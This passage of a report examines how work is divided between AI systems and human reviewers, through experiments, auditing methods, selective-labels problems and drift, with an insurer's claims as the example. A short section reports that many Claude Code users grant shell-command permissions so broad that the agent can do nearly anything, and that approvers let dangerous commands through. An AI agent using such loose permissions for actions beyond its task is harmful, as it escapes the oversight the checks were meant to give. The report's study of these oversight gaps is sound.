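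Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it allocated everything, and least willing if they had to do all the allocating. The researchers had expected them to like the shared arrangement best. A few participants didn't share the preference for handing over the allocation, and one found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed, which the experiment didn't offer. The preference was much weaker in the second experiment, where a person appeared to do the scheduling but the same program secretly did it. In that experiment, answers to only two of the 24 questions about satisfaction and teamwork differed significantly depending on who allocated.

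Participants allocated only once under each arrangement, without practice. They got faster at the assembly with practice, averaging 585 seconds in their first round and 519 in their third, which is about as much time as letting the robot allocate saved. Varying the order of the arrangements kept this improvement from distorting the comparison, but participants might well have become faster and better at allocating with practice too.

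The task also suited a computer, because the program knew roughly how long each worker would need for each task and only had to schedule the work. The Lego experiment doesn't test the insurer's harder problem, which is predicting whether the AI or an adjuster will be right about a claim.

### People and an AI dividing photographs

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) tested allocation where the outcome was uncertain. In the experiment, 449 crowdworkers labelled 100 photographs each, choosing from ten possible answers, and an image-recognition AI from Google labelled the same photographs. One group worked alone. A second group could hand any photograph to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers, and they earned five cents for each right answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

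For a third group, the AI handed photographs to people whenever its confidence score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone. A follow-up experiment with 453 other people was designed to improve how people handed over photographs. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Experiment | Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | AI labels everything | 77.0% |
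| First | People label everything | 71.7% |
| First | People choose what to hand to the AI | 74.0% |
| First | AI hands over photographs below the threshold | 87.0% |
| Follow-up | People choose what to hand to the AI | 74.8% |
| Follow-up | People choose, with advice on when to hand over | 76.7% |
| Follow-up | Software hands over whatever the person is unsure of | 77.5% |

In the first experiment, people with the button did worse than the AI would have done alone, and their small lead over people without it could be due to chance. The threshold added ten percentage points to the AI's accuracy, even though the people who helped the AI were less accurate than it on average. This worked because people and the AI made mistakes on different photographs. If every photograph had gone to whichever of them would get it right, accuracy would have been about 90%.

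The exact threshold mattered little, since every value between 0.65 and 0.81 gave an accuracy above 84%. Only 3 of the 146 people paired with the AI lowered its accuracy.

In this arrangement, which Fügener and colleagues describe as an AI delegating to people, the researchers wrote the rule and the software only applied it. By the division of powers used for the insurer, it is therefore a fixed rule, and the experiment didn't include a router. The rule is Chow's rule with free reviews, which puts the threshold at the reviewers' average accuracy.

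The 87% is also a calculation. People in the third group labeled all 100 photographs, and the researchers then counted only their answers for photographs where the AI's score was below the threshold. Nobody labeled a set of only difficult photographs, which might have been more tiring or more interesting. The researchers also left the cost of people's time out of the comparison.

### Why people delegate badly

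People might have used the button poorly because they disliked the AI, didn't know a good strategy, or misjudged their own answers. In the follow-up experiment, everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group was advised to hand over every photograph they rated below 4, and for another group the software handed those over automatically.

The advice raised the share of photographs that people handed over from 13% to 34%, which suggests that they had nothing against the AI. But accuracy rose by only about two points, and the automatic version was no better than the AI alone. The problem was people's certainty, which rose as photographs got easier among the 59 that at least 70% of people labeled correctly, but had almost nothing to do with difficulty among the other 41. As a result, people handed over the wrong photographs.

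Their ratings still contained some information. People who chose freely were right on 87% of the photographs they kept and rated 4, compared with 43% of those they kept and rated 1. A claims manager could therefore use adjusters' own certainty ratings if she checks them against results, as she would an AI's scores. She should also expect adjusters to change their ratings once a rule depends on them. In the group with automatic handovers, some people seem to have claimed certainty to keep their photographs.

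Feedback didn't solve the problem in another experiment, where one group saw the right answer, their own answer and the AI's after every photograph. They handed over 12.4% of the photographs to the AI, against 12.0% in a group without feedback, and were not significantly more accurate. Both groups got only a little over half of the photographs right, which may mean that many participants weren't trying hard. Even so, an insurer shouldn't assume that a supervisor will learn to allocate well just from eventually hearing how each claim turned out. She would probably learn more from a table of results by kind of claim.

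The threshold held up better when conditions changed. On blurred versions of the photographs, the AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, and people working alone got 48% right. A threshold of 0.50 raised the combined accuracy to about 63%, and every threshold below 0.95 did better than either the AI or people alone. The old threshold of 0.717 would therefore still have helped, though it was no longer the best. A threshold helps only if the AI gives lower scores to the photographs it gets wrong, and Doku's inversion zones show that this is not guaranteed.

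### The best mix for checking facts

A threshold determines which cases people get, but not whether they should see the AI's answers to those cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied both questions together. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to be well calibrated.

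The researchers began with 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability that each statement was true. For each probability, the researchers compared how often people were right with the AI's accuracy on its own. When the AI put the probability at 24%, people were right about 73% of the time, while answering "false" without asking anyone would have been right 76% of the time. When the AI put it at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the AI alone.

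The two accuracies crossed at 0.33 and 0.69, so the most accurate policy was to let the AI decide any statement outside that range and give people the rest, along with the AI's probability. The researchers tested this policy and four others on about 2,000 new participants. The AI alone would have been right on 73.3% of the statements.

| Who decides | What people learn from the AI | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
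|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Its probability for each statement | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the statements they get | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People, every time | Its probability for each statement | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, every time | Whether its probability is low, medium or high | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, every time | Nothing | 67.3% | 68.9% |

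The predictions were close, which supports setting thresholds from past results instead of testing every possible arrangement. The first two rows are almost identical, so dividing the statements well mattered far more than showing people the AI's probability for the ones they were assigned. However, if an organization requires people to make every decision, showing them the AI's probability helps considerably.

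People's measured accuracy also depended on whether they knew the AI's assessment. For statements that the AI rated as probably false, data from people working without AI would have predicted 61% accuracy, but people who knew of that rating reached 73%. An insurer that plans to show adjusters the AI's score should therefore measure their accuracy with the score visible.

The most accurate mix may not be the cheapest. People handled about 455 of every 1,000 statements, which produced 16 more correct answers than the AI alone. At the insurer's prices, those reviews would cost $4,550 and prevent $3,200 worth of mistakes, so leaving everything to the AI would be cheaper. A rule that included these prices would send statements to people only where they were at least five percentage points more accurate than the AI. People would then handle a narrower band of statements around 50%.

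Agarwal and colleagues also estimated whether a more elaborate system could do better. Adjusting the policy to differences between people, such as their effort or early results, added little to its predicted accuracy. Optimally combining each person's stated probability with the AI's also added little and would have reached 75.3%. More information about these participants would therefore have done little to improve a router. A team of specialists, or information about the topic of each statement, might help more, since the estimates used only the two probabilities.

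### Overconfidence and better AI

Like the people who labeled photographs, the fact-checkers overrated their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points when people decided every statement with the AI's help. Getting people to weight the AI's probability correctly would have added only 0.1 points. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it an even chance of being true, but this did little harm to the quality of their own information.

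Professionals may make different mistakes from crowdworkers. In an earlier experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident about their own readings. The best design in that experiment also assigned most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Experienced adjusters may resemble the radiologists more than the crowdworkers. If so, training to reduce overconfidence would achieve little, but a rule that lets the AI settle claims when its confidence is high would still help.

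In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the mix for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. The thresholds stayed at 0.33 and 0.69 because they depend on how people respond to a given probability, not on which AI produced it. But the new model's probabilities seldom fell between them, so the share of statements going to people dropped from 45.5% to 13.9%. Human review then added only about 0.4 percentage points to accuracy, or about four more right answers for every 139 reviews.

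This recalculation used no new participants, and people might respond differently to an AI they know to be better. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers checked. An insurer that measures a strong AI against old decisions faces the same problem, and may pay adjusters to correct answers that were already right.

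### What people want and what they choose

Survey respondents expressed more caution about handing over control than the Lego builders showed. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, such as travel, money and health, and each person judged one task from each area. When asked how much of a task an AI should do if it could do all of it, people answered "all" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. They trusted human workers and human-AI teams more than an AI alone.

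Some respondents wanted the AI to do most of the work while they kept the final decision, which Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy. One wanted an AI to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming it. Only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did, and the question went only to people who wanted at least some AI involvement.

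The Lego builders, who had tried all three arrangements, mostly preferred to give up the allocation. The stakes may explain much of the difference from the survey, because fetching a box of Lego matters little, whereas the survey included emotional support, for which 32% of answers rejected AI altogether. Experience may matter too. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, although they may have tried it because they already liked the idea.

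The survey also asked how much of a task an AI should do, not who should decide that. Someone might let an AI handle all her travel bookings but want to set the spending limit herself. A written rule would let her do that without approving each booking. Approving each case doesn't guarantee control, since Anthropic's testers had the final say over every command and still let most of the dangerous ones through.

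### A person with data, and months of work

The people who allocated badly in these experiments had little information. Those who labeled photographs knew how accurate the AI was overall, but not which kinds of photograph it tended to mislabel. They also had to decide on the spot, 100 times in a row. The insurer's managers can study thousands of past claims, discuss a draft rule and test it before it affects anyone. The researchers set their thresholds in much the same way, and those thresholds performed well.

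None of these experiments gave participants that opportunity. The crowdworkers who wrote keyword rules for Lai and colleagues improved on a model's precision after about ten minutes. This is encouraging, but they weren't competing against a router. A fair test would have several claims managers each write a rule using the same past claims that developers use to train a router, then compare all the rules and the router on later claims. The comparison should include the cost of writing the rules and training the router.

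The experiments also didn't test the proposal design, in which a person approves or rejects an allocation that an AI suggests. They therefore can't show whether adding an approver would produce better or worse allocations than the threshold alone.

The experiments were also short. The Lego session lasted 90 minutes, and labeling the photographs took about an hour. Over months, adjusters who see only the claims that are difficult for the AI might become very good at them, or they might become exhausted and forget how to handle ordinary ones. Their feelings about the arrangement could also change. Gombolay and colleagues point out that their participants were students and young professionals whose jobs the robot didn't threaten, and that factory workers might feel differently about a robot that assigned their tasks every day for years.

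## Auditing where the cases went

Suppose the customer with the ruined kitchen floor complains, and the insurer gives the file to an internal auditor. She wants to know why the claim went to the AI and whether an adjuster would have handled it better. She can find the reason in good records, but they can't show whether the AI was the right choice, because no adjuster decided this claim.

### What to record

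| Design | What to save with every claim | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| People fix rules | Rule version, the facts the software checked, the confidence score, the AI's version, and every rule that matched | Apply the same rule again |
| AI proposes | The proposal as the approver saw it, her name, when she opened it, when she answered and what she answered | Tell a considered yes from a quick click or an expired veto |
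| AI routes | Router version, all its inputs, its estimated accuracies for the AI and the adjuster, and the cutoff | Run the router again and see how close the choice was |

Some allocations depend on other cases as well as the one being allocated. Under the storm rule, the record has to include the queue length. In DeCCaF, the fraud-detection system, a case may go to the AI only because the best analyst was already at capacity. To explain that allocation, an auditor needs to see the rest of the batch and the analysts' capacity limits.

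Approval times are useful mainly for identifying supervisors who didn't read the file. A supervisor who approves in one second can't have read it, but a slower approval is little evidence that she did, as Yan's experiment showed.

Whatever the design, the software should also save the AI's own answer on claims that go to adjusters. The AI has usually produced that answer already to score the claim, so saving it takes almost no extra work, and it makes the later comparison with the adjusters much easier.

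### Replaying a rule and explaining a router

An auditor can replay a written rule exactly. The burst-pipe claim was for $3,800, nobody was hurt, and the AI's score was, say, 0.93, so the rule gives the claim to the AI every time she applies it. She can also change one value and see that a score of 0.89 would have sent the claim to an adjuster. She needs the original score, because an updated AI may score the same file differently. The replay won't show why the AI was 93% sure, because nobody can read the model that produced the score.

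She can rerun a router too, if the insurer or its vendor has kept the old version. Getting the same result confirms the record but doesn't explain the decision. The router's accuracy estimates help more. If it estimated 85% accuracy for the AI and 99% for the adjuster, the gap was well above the five points that justify a review at the insurer's prices, though she still doesn't know how the router arrived at 99%.

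One remedy is a simpler model that imitates the router, such as a small decision tree. A high overall agreement rate can hide the tree's errors on cases sent to people. In the claims example, the router sends only 200 of a day's 1,000 claims to adjusters, so a tree that always predicted "AI" would match it on 80% of claims. A tree that matches the router on 97% still gets 30 claims wrong, and if all 30 are among those sent to adjusters, it is wrong about 15% of that group. The auditor should therefore ask for the agreement rate separately for each destination.

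A model that imitates decisions well may not use the same criteria as the people who made them. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) applied a similar idea to Reddit's human moderators. For each of 60 communities, it trained a model on past moderation decisions and extracted the expressions that best predicted them. In a fantasy football community that bans threads about a user's own team, one pattern involved phrases such as "thinking about". These phrases may predict what the moderators do even though no moderator objects to the phrases themselves.

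Developers can avoid this gap by building the router out of rules. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026), each decision tree either answers a case or defers it to the next tree, and a model that people can't interpret handles the cases the last tree defers. The trees convert into a list with one rule for every branch that ends in an answer, so three trees with eight such branches each make 24 rules. The list describes the routing exactly because it is the router. An insurer could have adjusters handle the deferred claims instead, but the trees would then settle the other claims, replacing the insurer's AI as well as its router.

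*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that first estimates concepts people understand, then bases its answer on them. For a claim, these might be "old stain" or "leak inside a wall". The paper reports that the model can explain why it defers a decision. The auditor would still have to check the concepts, because the model might estimate "leak inside a wall" when the leak was under the sink.

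A router built on a language model can write a reason for each allocation. The reason may be plausible without describing what determined the allocation, but the auditor can test it. If the stated reason is the plumber's invoice, she can substitute an ordinary invoice and run the saved router again. If the claim still goes to an adjuster, the invoice wasn't decisive. Little published evidence seems to exist on how often routers' explanations pass such tests, so the insurer would have to test perhaps a hundred of its own router's explanations before relying on them.

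### Long rule lists and Reddit's AutoModerator

Software can replay 400 rules as exactly as four, but people can't understand them as easily. Suppose the insurer's list has grown to 40 rules. One sends every injury claim to a person, and another lets the AI keep any claim it scores below 0.70. A minor injury claim with a score of 0.60 matches both, so who gets it depends on the order of the rules. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million combinations, so nobody can check them all by reading.

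Reddit's AutoModerator, which a moderator named Chad Birch developed in 2013, shows how lists of rules work in practice. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that it removed about 103.6 million pieces of content in 2021, or 58.9% of everything that moderators removed. Many of its rules remove a post instead of sending it to someone, but tracing a removed post back to a rule is the same task as tracing one that was sent to a person. Each rule can combine several checks, such as one word list for the title and another for the body, and it acts only if all of them match.

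Song and colleagues interviewed five moderators who had written such rules. Two found it hard to tell which part of a post had triggered which rule, and one of them sometimes couldn't find the word responsible. Moderators can attach a reason to each rule, which then appears in the log next to the action, but it doesn't identify the matching word, and someone has to keep it up to date. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) criticizes AutoModerator for allowing unlimited conditions in one rule, which can overwhelm users. The paper's own tool allows only words to include and words to exclude. Android Authority describes AutoModerator rules that may be years old, written by people who have since disappeared from the community.

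Five interviews can't show how common these problems are, and better software could fix some of them. Song and colleagues built a tool that runs a draft rule on existing posts and highlights both the words that triggered it and the part of the rule they matched. In their study with 20 moderators, it helped them find likely errors quickly. The highlighting is exact because the rule is text. The insurer could do something similar by removing one of its 40 rules, replaying a month of claims and listing the claims whose routing changes.

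Reddit is now giving up some of that exactness. Its Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a rule written in plain language, and will eventually take over enforcement from AutoModerator, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). More than 700 communities have tested it. Moderators can preview a rule's effects and review logs afterwards, according to a Reddit statement quoted by Social Media Today. Anyone can read a rule like "no threads about your own team", but an auditor can't reproduce the decisions made under it from the text alone. She would need the same version of the model, which might still give a different answer.

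Rules are therefore easier to replay than routers, but they are reliably easier to understand only when the list is short and few rules overlap. An auditor can learn more at a glance from a router's record of two estimated accuracies and a cutoff than from 40 rules with exceptions. The insurer's written rule still fits in a sentence or two, so it is clearly easier to audit than a router.

A log can fully explain a decision that was wrong. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (Jhaver, Birman and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 16 moderators about AutoModerator. MIT Technology Review's account of that research, *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), describes how a keyword rule can remove a discussion of a politician's offensive remark because the post quotes it. The log would fully explain the removal, but the moderators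 would still have to restore the post.

### Errors that nobody sees

The moderators whom Song and colleagues interviewed had trouble finding wrongly removed posts. They relied on complaints from the people who wrote them and on a log that one moderator seldom searched. The insurer has the same difficulty. Suppose the AI makes 14 mistakes a day on the 700 claims it settles, and ten of them are overpayments, which nobody complains about. Even if all four wrongly refused customers complain, the insurer will see an error rate of about 0.6% instead of 2%. Adjusters' mistakes are just as easy to miss if the company treats an adjuster's answer as the right one.

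The selective labels problem arises when an earlier decision about a case determines whether anyone learns the right answer to it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of courts, which find out whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Doctors have long known a related problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for further testing.

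Statistical corrections commonly assume that every case had some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people may decide some easy cases the same way every time. A fixed threshold breaks the assumption by design. If the AI settles every claim it scores at 0.98, reviewing more claims scored at 0.85 won't show how accurate it is at 0.98.

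A router can make the problem worse by learning from its own choices. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that uses human feedback to learn when to defer, but the feedback arrives late and only for the cases it deferred. If a router like this wrongly rated the AI as good at slow leaks, it would send few of them to adjusters and so receive little evidence of the mistake.

### Random checks in both directions

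The insurer needs people to check some of the claims that the AI settled, and software should pick those claims at random. A supervisor should also be allowed to pick suspicious files, since she will probably catch more errors per check that way. But her results won't show the overall error rate, because she may pick files based on unrecorded hunches. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines choices made by someone who sees more than the algorithm does, and finds that the data can then narrow some answers only to a range.

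Checking 5% of the 700 automatic claims means 35 checks a day, or 700 in 20 working days. The auditor should expect 14 errors in those 700 checks if the AI's error rate is 2%, and 28 if it is 4%. The count will vary by chance, usually between 7 and 21 at the lower rate and between 18 and 38 at the higher one, so 20 days are usually enough to tell the two rates apart. One day is too short, because the expected counts are then 0.7 and 1.4. The checks cost $350 a day, about 4% of the $8,800 the insurer expects to spend on reviews and mistakes.

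But the people who check have to be more accurate than the AI. Suppose the insurer uses ordinary adjusters who are right on 95% of every kind of claim, and the only answers are pay or refuse. They would catch about 13 of the AI's 14 errors but also wrongly dispute about 34 of its 686 right answers. The insurer would then estimate the AI's error rate at nearly 7%, when the true rate is 2%. A senior adjuster could settle the roughly 47 disagreements, which is much less work than checking all 700 claims.

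An auditor who finds no errors in n random checks can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 300 clean checks the limit is 1%, because an AI with a 1% error rate would get through 300 checks without a mistake only about 5% of the time. To have the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, she would need 3,000 clean checks.

Rare kinds of claim need a higher sampling rate. If only 20 of the 700 claims each day involve frozen pipes, a 5% sample includes about one of them a day, and 300 checks would take about 300 days. Checking all 20 every day would take 15 days. The auditor then has to weight the results by how common each kind of claim is, or the extra frozen-pipe claims will distort the overall error rate.

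Adjusters' decisions need random checks as well. They decide 300 claims a day, so a 5% sample is 15 a day, or 300 in 20 days, of which 100 come from the hardest group. A second adjuster should decide each sampled claim without seeing the first answer. If both are right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 10 of those 100 hardest claims. If they are right only 55% of the time, as in the example with uneven reviewers, they will disagree on about half, and the managers would notice a problem without knowing the right answer to any claim.

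Finding out which adjuster was right might require sending an inspector to open the wall. Agreement between adjusters is weaker evidence than disagreement, because misleading photographs can fool both of them in the same way.

### Comparing the AI with people on the same claims

The adjusters' error rate alone doesn't show whether claims went to the right place, because the AI might have made even more mistakes on the same claims. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate how much deferring cases to humans changes accuracy.

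If the insurer has saved the AI's answers on deferred claims, the auditor can measure the effect of deferral by subtracting the AI's accuracy on those claims from the adjusters' accuracy. In the first version of the claims example, adjusters are right on 285 of the 300 deferred claims and the AI would have been right on 230, so deferral raises accuracy on those claims by about 18 percentage points. Accuracy over all 1,000 claims rises by only 5.5 points, because the other 700 don't change. Palomba and colleagues point out that researchers usually report the change over all cases, which understates the effect of deferral on the deferred cases.

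The average can hide harm to one group. When reviewers are uneven, deferral adds 14 points on the middle group of claims but subtracts five on the hardest. Palomba and colleagues tested deferral on chest X-rays. When the AI kept about 80% of the images, handing the rest to people raised accuracy by about 26 points for male patients. The gain for female patients was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that deferral benefited men but not women, which seems too strong, since the test set had fewer than 900 images and people read only about a fifth of them.

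The random checks show how ordinary adjusters would have decided the claims that the AI settled. If they decide 700 of these claims without seeing the AI's decision, they will make about 35 mistakes, compared with the AI's 14. Leaving those claims with the AI was therefore right, even though it got some of them wrong.

An outside auditor may not be able to get the AI's answers on deferred claims, but she can still compare claims on either side of the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. A claim scored at 0.89 is probably much like one scored at 0.91, but the rule sends the first to an adjuster and leaves the second with the AI. If adjusters are right on 95% of claims just below 0.90 and the AI is right on 90% of those just above, deferral raises accuracy by about five percentage points at the threshold.

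Palomba and colleagues note that the difference should be near zero if the threshold maximizes accuracy. If reviews cost money, the difference should equal the smallest gain that justifies the cost of a review, which is five points for the insurer. A larger difference would mean that the threshold is too low and more claims should go to adjusters.

The comparison requires many claims near the threshold, and the right answer for each. With 200 checked claims on either side, the margin of error is about five points, as large as the difference. Our insurer couldn't make the comparison because its scores cluster at 0.60, 0.85 and 0.98. Palomba and colleagues tried the method on four real datasets, and many of their estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, possibly because the test sets were small. One exception was on hate speech, where people were about 35 points more accurate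 than the AI at a threshold where the AI kept 90% of the cases.

The method also assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. A dollar limit could be used in the same way as a score, but contractors who learn about the $5,000 limit may start sending invoices for $4,990. The auditor should therefore look for a cluster of claims just on one side of the threshold, and check that claims on both sides have similar features. She can also repeat the comparison at a false threshold, such as 0.95, where the allocation doesn't change. Palomba and colleagues found differences at false thresholds too in a set of galaxy photographs, so they advised caution about the real result. Adjusters may also try harder on claims they know the AI found difficult, which would add to the apparent benefit of deferral.

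Even a sound estimate applies only to claims near the threshold. The insurer's adjusters could look like a good investment at 0.90 while making outcomes worse for claims at 0.60.

A router allows the same comparison if it gives each case a single deferral score and sends everything above a cutoff to people. The insurer has to save the cutoff and every claim's score, or at least the claims' ranking by score. DeCCaF has no such cutoff, because its solver weighs each case against the rest of the batch. An auditor of such a system would need the AI's saved answers or some random assignment. Palomba and colleagues consider it impractical or unethical to choose at random who decides a case. The insurer can avoid that objection by having an adjuster also answer a random sample of the AI's claims for comparison, with the AI's decision standing unless the check finds a mistake.

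## Detecting drift in scores, people and rules

An audit covers claims that the insurer has already settled. An allocation that passes in March can be wrong by June if the claims, the AI, the adjusters or the rules have changed. It helps to measure each of these separately, because when more claims start going to adjusters, the claims may have become harder, or the AI may have started giving lower scores to the same kind of claim.

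### When the incoming cases change

Managers set a threshold using past cases, but new cases may differ. For example, a cold winter brings more claims for frozen pipes, and new phones take sharper photographs. The AI may still be good at ranking claims by how likely it is to be right, even if all its scores shift up or down relative to the threshold.

In 2023, Google tested a breast-screening AI at two London screening services without letting its recommendations influence women's care. The AI recommends a recall, which means calling a woman back for more tests, when its score passes a threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first threshold came from 2016 data. It would have made the AI recall 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader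 recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI ranked the images as well as it had in earlier tests, so the researchers only had to change the threshold, which they did after about two weeks. The AI's recall rates then fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The researchers could react within two weeks because they watched the recall rate, which is available before anyone is diagnosed. Screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women in the trial, so a measure based on missed cancers would have taken much longer to show a problem. Even so, Kelly and colleagues warn that large week-to-week differences make drift hard to detect. The insurer's equivalent of the recall rate is the share of claims that adjusters review. Managers should compare this share with the same season in earlier years, since a rise every January may be normal.

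### When an update moves the scores

Suppose the AI's vendor releases an update that raises the scores of the 200 middle-group claims from 0.85 to 0.92. The AI is still right on only 85% of them, but their scores now exceed the unchanged threshold of 0.90. The AI therefore settles these claims itself, and the share of all claims that adjusters review falls from 30% to 10%. In the example with uneven reviewers, adjusters are right on 99% of the middle group, so each of these claims now costs $30 instead of $12. Each day, the insurer loses $3,600 and makes 28 more mistakes.

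At first the update looks like an improvement because the queue shrinks, the insurer spends $2,000 a day less on reviews, and the AI's average score rises from about 0.92 to 0.93. Complaints arrive weeks later, if at all, but the drop in the review share is visible on the first day.

A tool for sorting academic job applications had much the same problem. It places each application in one of four priority tiers by applying fixed cutoffs to a score, and it retrains whenever the hiring committee labels another application. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) tested it on invented CVs in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*. As the number of labels rose from 24 to 120, its ranking hardly improved, but its confidence increased. As a result, the share of applications in the top and bottom tiers rose from 4% to 60%, although the correct share was 50%.

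Totals can also hide changes in individual cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* describes a Norwegian study that ran an older and a newer version of one AI on 117,709 past examinations. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%. For 200 cancers found between screenings, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44.5%, but 24 of them lost the top score and 23 others gained it. An insurer that compared only the share of claims sent for review before and after an update would miss changes like these, so it should compare the versions claim by claim.

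An AI's scores can shift even when the AI itself hasn't changed. At a Scottish breast-screening service, a software upgrade on the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women an AI would have recalled at an unchanged threshold. The monthly rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it, while the first human reader's rate stayed below 8% throughout. The evaluators ended up with separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.27 and 0.43.

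The software around an AI can even change who handles a case. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a later trial at the same service in which the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those in the study, never reached the AI. An old coding error caused this by ending a staff member's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Human readers alone handled these cases, though nobody had decided that they should. A daily count of the images reaching the AI would have revealed the problem.

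Before accepting an update, the insurer can run last month's 20,000 claims through the new version and list those it would route differently, which in the example would be 4,000. The managers could then raise the threshold to 0.95, which would restore the old allocation because the easy claims still score about 0.98. They should also run this test before updating software that handles claims before the AI does, such as an app that compresses customers' photographs. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* presents regular monitoring across updates as a practical alternative to clinical trials.

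### When the reviewers change

A router's estimates of the adjusters' accuracy also go out of date. Adjusters tire during the day, lose practice at claims they no longer see, and improve with training. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If the insurer's adjusters lost 11 percentage points on the middle group, they would be right on 88% of those claims. Reviewing a claim would then cost $34, compared with $30 for leaving it with the AI. Reviews of this group stop being worthwhile when the adjusters' accuracy falls below 90%.

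Some new routers take tiredness into account. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built one that counts how many cases the person has already handled in a session. They trained it on simulated people whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines. In tests on four image datasets, it beat the best ordinary router by between 0.9 and 3 percentage points in accuracy, averaged over different ways of splitting the work between person and AI. On one dataset, the advantage was about five points with people who tired quickly and less than one point with people who hardly tired. So an insurer should first find out whether its adjusters tire enough to justify such a router.

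Mou and colleagues' router learns how accuracy usually changes over a session, without assuming a particular curve, and also uses whether the person got recent cases right. In a test with photographs, the simulated reviewers followed the accuracy of three real people, which had changed during a labeling session. The router scored 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points higher than one that didn't account for time. Almost all of this gain came from the usual pattern over time, since withholding the recent results lowered the score by at most 0.36 points. A simpler version, with a separate deferral setting for each point in the session, did about as well.

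This suggests that a manager could get much of the benefit from a written rule. If a table of results by hour shows that adjusters consistently do worse before lunch, she can send them fewer claims then. Recent results are more useful when someone has an unusually bad day, which can't be predicted from a timetable.

As with the fraud analysts, she should compare adjusters only on similar claims. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to decide who gets a case.

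### When exceptions pile up

Rules can drift because people keep adding to them. Claude Code users can write rules that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking first. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. Rules that allowed any command accounted for 5%, and rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program, accounted for another 43%. A Python program can, for example, delete files or send data elsewhere. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

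Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures measure how widespread the permissions were, but not how much harm they did.

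Each rule probably saved the user from a prompt they had already approved many times, and approval fatigue makes such a rule tempting. The user has no similar reason to delete it later. The agent may end up able to do nearly anything, although the user only decided to stop a few annoying interruptions.

An insurer's exceptions can outlast their purpose in the same way. The storm rule lets the AI settle middle-group claims whenever 250 are waiting. Suppose adjusters review only middle-group claims, and 200 arrive each day. If several adjusters leave and capacity falls to 150, the queue reaches 250 after five days. From then on, the storm rule gives the AI about 50 claims a day even in dry weather, at a cost of $900. The rule's text hasn't changed, so managers will notice only if they track how many claims each exception allocates.

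### How a retrained router confirms its own habits

Retraining can fail to correct drift because of the selective labels problem if the router learns only from claims that people reviewed. After the update in the example, no adjuster sees the claims scored at 0.92, so each retrained router will keep leaving them with the AI.

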